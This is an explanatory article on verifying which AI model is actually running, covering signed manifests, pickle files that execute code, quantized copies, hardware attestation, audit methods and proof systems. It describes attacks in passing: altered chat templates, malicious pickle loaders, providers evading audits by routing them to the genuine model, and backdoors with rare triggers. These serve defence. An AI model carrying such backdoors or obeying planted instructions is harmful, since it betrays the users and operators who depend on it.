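| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Tokenizer | b204 | b204 |
| Chat template | 91af | e3d8 |

If an attacker adds a line to the chat template, which is the text that the server wraps around every prompt, the signature check fails for the whole model even though the weights are intact. The command in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* stops with an error on any such mismatch.

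The attacker could also put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match it. If the attacker signed the altered manifest with a different key, the signature would be valid but in the attacker's name. The user therefore has to tell the software whose signature to expect.

This check also passes if a thief signs with the publisher's stolen login. The public log can't prevent that, but it lets the publisher find a signature it never made.

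A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings, which publishers often leave out when they sign the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack.

### Formats that run code

Some model files can run an attacker's code while they load. Pickle, a Python file format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. These instructions can import and call functions, so a malicious file can call the function that runs operating-system commands and give it the attacker's command. Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only data.

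*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including models from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI.

A valid signature on a pickle file shows who signed it, but the code inside may still be harmful. An attacker may have altered the file before the publisher signed it, or the publisher may be the attacker. Users also have to check the signature before they load the file, because loading it runs the code.

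Scanners look for dangerous instructions without running them, but many harmless models use the same functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. All 706 either had no scan result on Hugging Face or were labeled "unsafe" there, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary files is probably lower. Qin and colleagues' scanner flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless files and caught all 92 malicious ones, on a benchmark they built themselves.

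Refusing all pickle files is simpler for an operator who doesn't need them. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model to Safetensors, so the operator still has to check which file the server loads.

### The copy that people run

Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits (often 4 instead of 16) to save memory. Someone other than the publisher usually makes this copy, and the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. The maker can sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if the maker had added a backdoor.

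To link a quantized copy to the original model, a third party has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. Many of the files may still be reproducible, since the check covered only what the repositories recorded. In a trial on four repositories, they supplied a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, both missing from the model descriptions, and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary x86 processors.

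The compiler setting changes how the processor rounds, and therefore which numbers end up in the file. Turning one feature off made two types of processor produce identical files, with no measurable loss of quality in the tested model. Publishers could close much of this gap by recording a few more details.

### Who signs in 2026

NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue. IBM has signed its Granite models since version 4.0, which *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) dates to October 2025. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing experimental. IBM used Sigstore up to version 4.2 and switched to ordinary certificates with 5.0. Neither company's instructions for certificates include checking a public log, so a user who follows them loses that way of noticing a stolen key.

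OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs each model automatically when someone uploads it. This takes no effort from the publisher, but the signature then shows only which account uploaded the model. Similarly, Ruoti and co-authors (2026) studied 16.1 million code changes on GitHub and found that, of the signed changes, GitHub had signed most automatically.

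There appears to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face for 2026. The site held 2.7 million models in April, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), so signing by a few large publishers is weak evidence of how common it is among the rest. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compares four registries, including Hugging Face, and concludes that requiring signatures increases their number and that dedicated tools improve their quality.

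### Which model is answering

Customers who use a model through an interface never see its files. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might run in place of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized or fine-tuned version, or another company's model. Replies can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that degraded replies for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions.

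| Evidence | What the customer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's word | Nothing | The provider may be wrong or lying |
| Attestation with a hash of the weights | A provider with suitable hardware, and the expected hash | The machine's owner may be able to forge it |
| Recomputing sampled outputs | The weights, and usually the provider's random seed | Small changes can look like numerical noise |
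| Statistical test of the text | The weights, or trusted samples from the genuine model | Closely related models write alike |

A provider can sign each reply along with the name of the model. *AEX* (2026) proposes such records and presents them as weaker than proof of which model ran but easier to deploy. The records can expose a relay that alters a reply in transit. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider suspected of cheating would be signing its own records.

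### Putting the weights in the report

An ordinary attestation report covers the software a machine started with, but not the model's weights, which the server reads from disk later. Tinfoil's Modelwrap extends the report to cover them (Tinfoil, 2026). It splits the model's files into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, and combines the hashes until one root hash remains. The root hash goes into the kernel's start-up settings, which the report covers. Whenever the server reads a block, the kernel checks it against the root hash and rejects any block that doesn't match.

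The extra hashes add 0.8% to the model's size. In the slowest case, loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer. Generating text was no slower, because the weights were already in GPU memory by then. For the same reason, the kernel can't detect later damage to that memory, such as the bit flips in the GPUHammer attack.

Anyone can compute the root hash of a public model, but if the model is secret, customers can confirm only that the hash hasn't changed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also ties the weights, the system prompt and the user's input to each output, so a customer can check a particular answer. All these checks depend on the hardware, and someone with a stolen Intel key could forge a report containing any hash.

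A customer should ask what a provider's attestation covers. For example, Cohere's *Remote Attestation* promises confirmation of "the exact code you expect", which may not include the weights.

### Recomputing the answers

An auditor who has the weights can run the same prompt and compare the answers, but an honest provider's answer may differ. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits:

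(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on the chip, the software and how many other requests are in the batch, which changes the results slightly. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a slight change can determine which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.

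Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids comparing whole answers. The auditor feeds the provider's reply into the model and checks each token separately, given the provider's earlier tokens. When a model samples its text, the server adds random numbers to the tokens' scores and picks the highest total. If the auditor has the provider's random seed, the auditor can add the same numbers and compute:

gap = highest total − total of the token the provider returned

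The gap is zero when the tokens match, which happens more than 98% of the time with an honest provider. A slightly altered model may still match on more than 95% of tokens, so the auditor has to average over many of them. Detecting 4-bit quantization reliably took about 300 tokens, and detecting lower precision in the KV cache took 1,000 to 5,000. When honest providers might be using different GPUs, the method couldn't reliably detect a small change in one model's temperature (the setting that controls how random the text is).

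The provider does no extra work, and the auditor can process a finished reply several times faster than the provider generated it. If the provider also sends compressed records of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization. But those records don't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write the reply some other way and run the right model on it afterwards, though this would save little computation.

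Providers could also remove the noise. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that recomputes tokens in a fixed order before releasing them, and rolls back if the new tokens differ from the originals.

### Testing the text alone

Most providers don't share their random seeds, but *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text of the replies and a local copy of the claimed model. It measures how improbable each reply is under that model, adjusts for the provider's probable temperature, and counts the replies that still look very unusual. Honest providers use different settings, so the alarm threshold allows for a range of them.

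On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, when a provider replaced 10% of replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time using 200 requests. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Mei and colleagues constructed the dishonest services by mixing actual replies from substitute models with genuine ones, so the test hasn't been tried against a provider who was trying to evade it.

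The test did worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. When that release ran on its developer's platform and wrote long replies, the test detected it no more than 7% of the time, even when the release supplied a quarter of the replies. In at least 79% of audits, the test also flagged a service that openly added its own system prompt, so an alarm doesn't by itself prove fraud.

A provider that recognises an audit could send it to the genuine model and send everyone else's requests to a cheaper one. Audits should therefore look like ordinary traffic. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a method that requires the provider to commit to a record of the model's internal activity before the auditor asks about it. The method adds at most 2.1% overhead when the server handles 32 requests at once.

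### When the weights are secret

A customer without the weights can still compare a reseller's answers with those from the official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model endpoints at three unofficial resellers, using prompts that tend to draw different answers from different models, and 11 failed the identity test. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof, because the test is probabilistic and poor performance can have other causes.

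Cryptographic proofs could eventually do better by letting a provider publish a commitment to its secret weights and later prove that it used them, without revealing them. These proofs take a lot of computation to produce. Song's system took about 450 seconds on a GPU to produce one for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The system checks random samples, and at its default setting it tolerates errors in just under half of the model's computation. Lowering that limit to 10% makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work to produce.

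Numerical differences also cause trouble for proof systems, many of which work on a simplified copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) found that their copy agreed with the normal model on the most likely next token only about 85% of the time. Song instead checks each sampled operation against the rounding error the real server should produce.

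*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a provider can fill most of a large model's secret weights with zeros and simple patterns. The provider can then produce a valid proof for the large model while doing only the work of a small one.

### What a genuine model can still do

Even if the hospital has verified the signature and knows from attestation that the same weights are answering, the model could still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. If the backdoor was in the weights when the publisher signed them, every hash matches. Liu and Tsai note that repeating the quantization doesn't help if the original weights are malicious, because quantizing them correctly reproduces the malicious copy exactly.

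A genuine model without a backdoor can still follow instructions planted in a letter it reads, as Nguyen and Husain's tests showed.

Only testing can show how a model behaves, but signatures and attestation can tie the test results to a particular model. In the *Attestable Audit* (2026) design, an auditor's program runs a benchmark inside an enclave and certifies the score together with the hash of the weights. A customer who finds the same hash in the server's attestation report knows the score belongs to the model now answering, even if the weights are secret.

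Auditors can inspect the model's internals in the same way. Tinfoil (2026) reports that Pour Demain, which works on AI policy, ran an open-source inspection tool on a 744-billion-parameter model in an enclave, with an overhead of 33 to 38%.

But a good score says little about rare triggers. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, the chance that a benchmark of 10,000 ordinary prompts includes it is:

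1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 1%

### What each view accepts as proof

Supporters of identity checks consider it enough that a named publisher has validly signed every file and that the server loading the files has also proved its identity. This works well if the hospital runs the model on its own machines, because its staff control what happens after the check. It works less well with an outside provider, because mutual TLS identifies the server but not the model it has loaded.

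Supporters of hardware proof want a fresh attestation report that contains the weights' hash. Connecting that hash to the publisher takes another step, because an OpenSSF manifest lists a hash for each file, while Modelwrap's root hash covers a whole disk image. The hospital has to verify the signed files, build the image from them and compare its root hash with the one in the report. If the weights are secret, the hospital has to rely on the vendor or an auditor to do this.

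Supporters of limits on behaviour don't accept a signature or a report as proof that a model behaves well. They want test results for the exact model, then evidence from each task that the agent stayed within its limits. Those limits apply to whichever model is running, so they would give the hospital some protection even if the provider had swapped the model.
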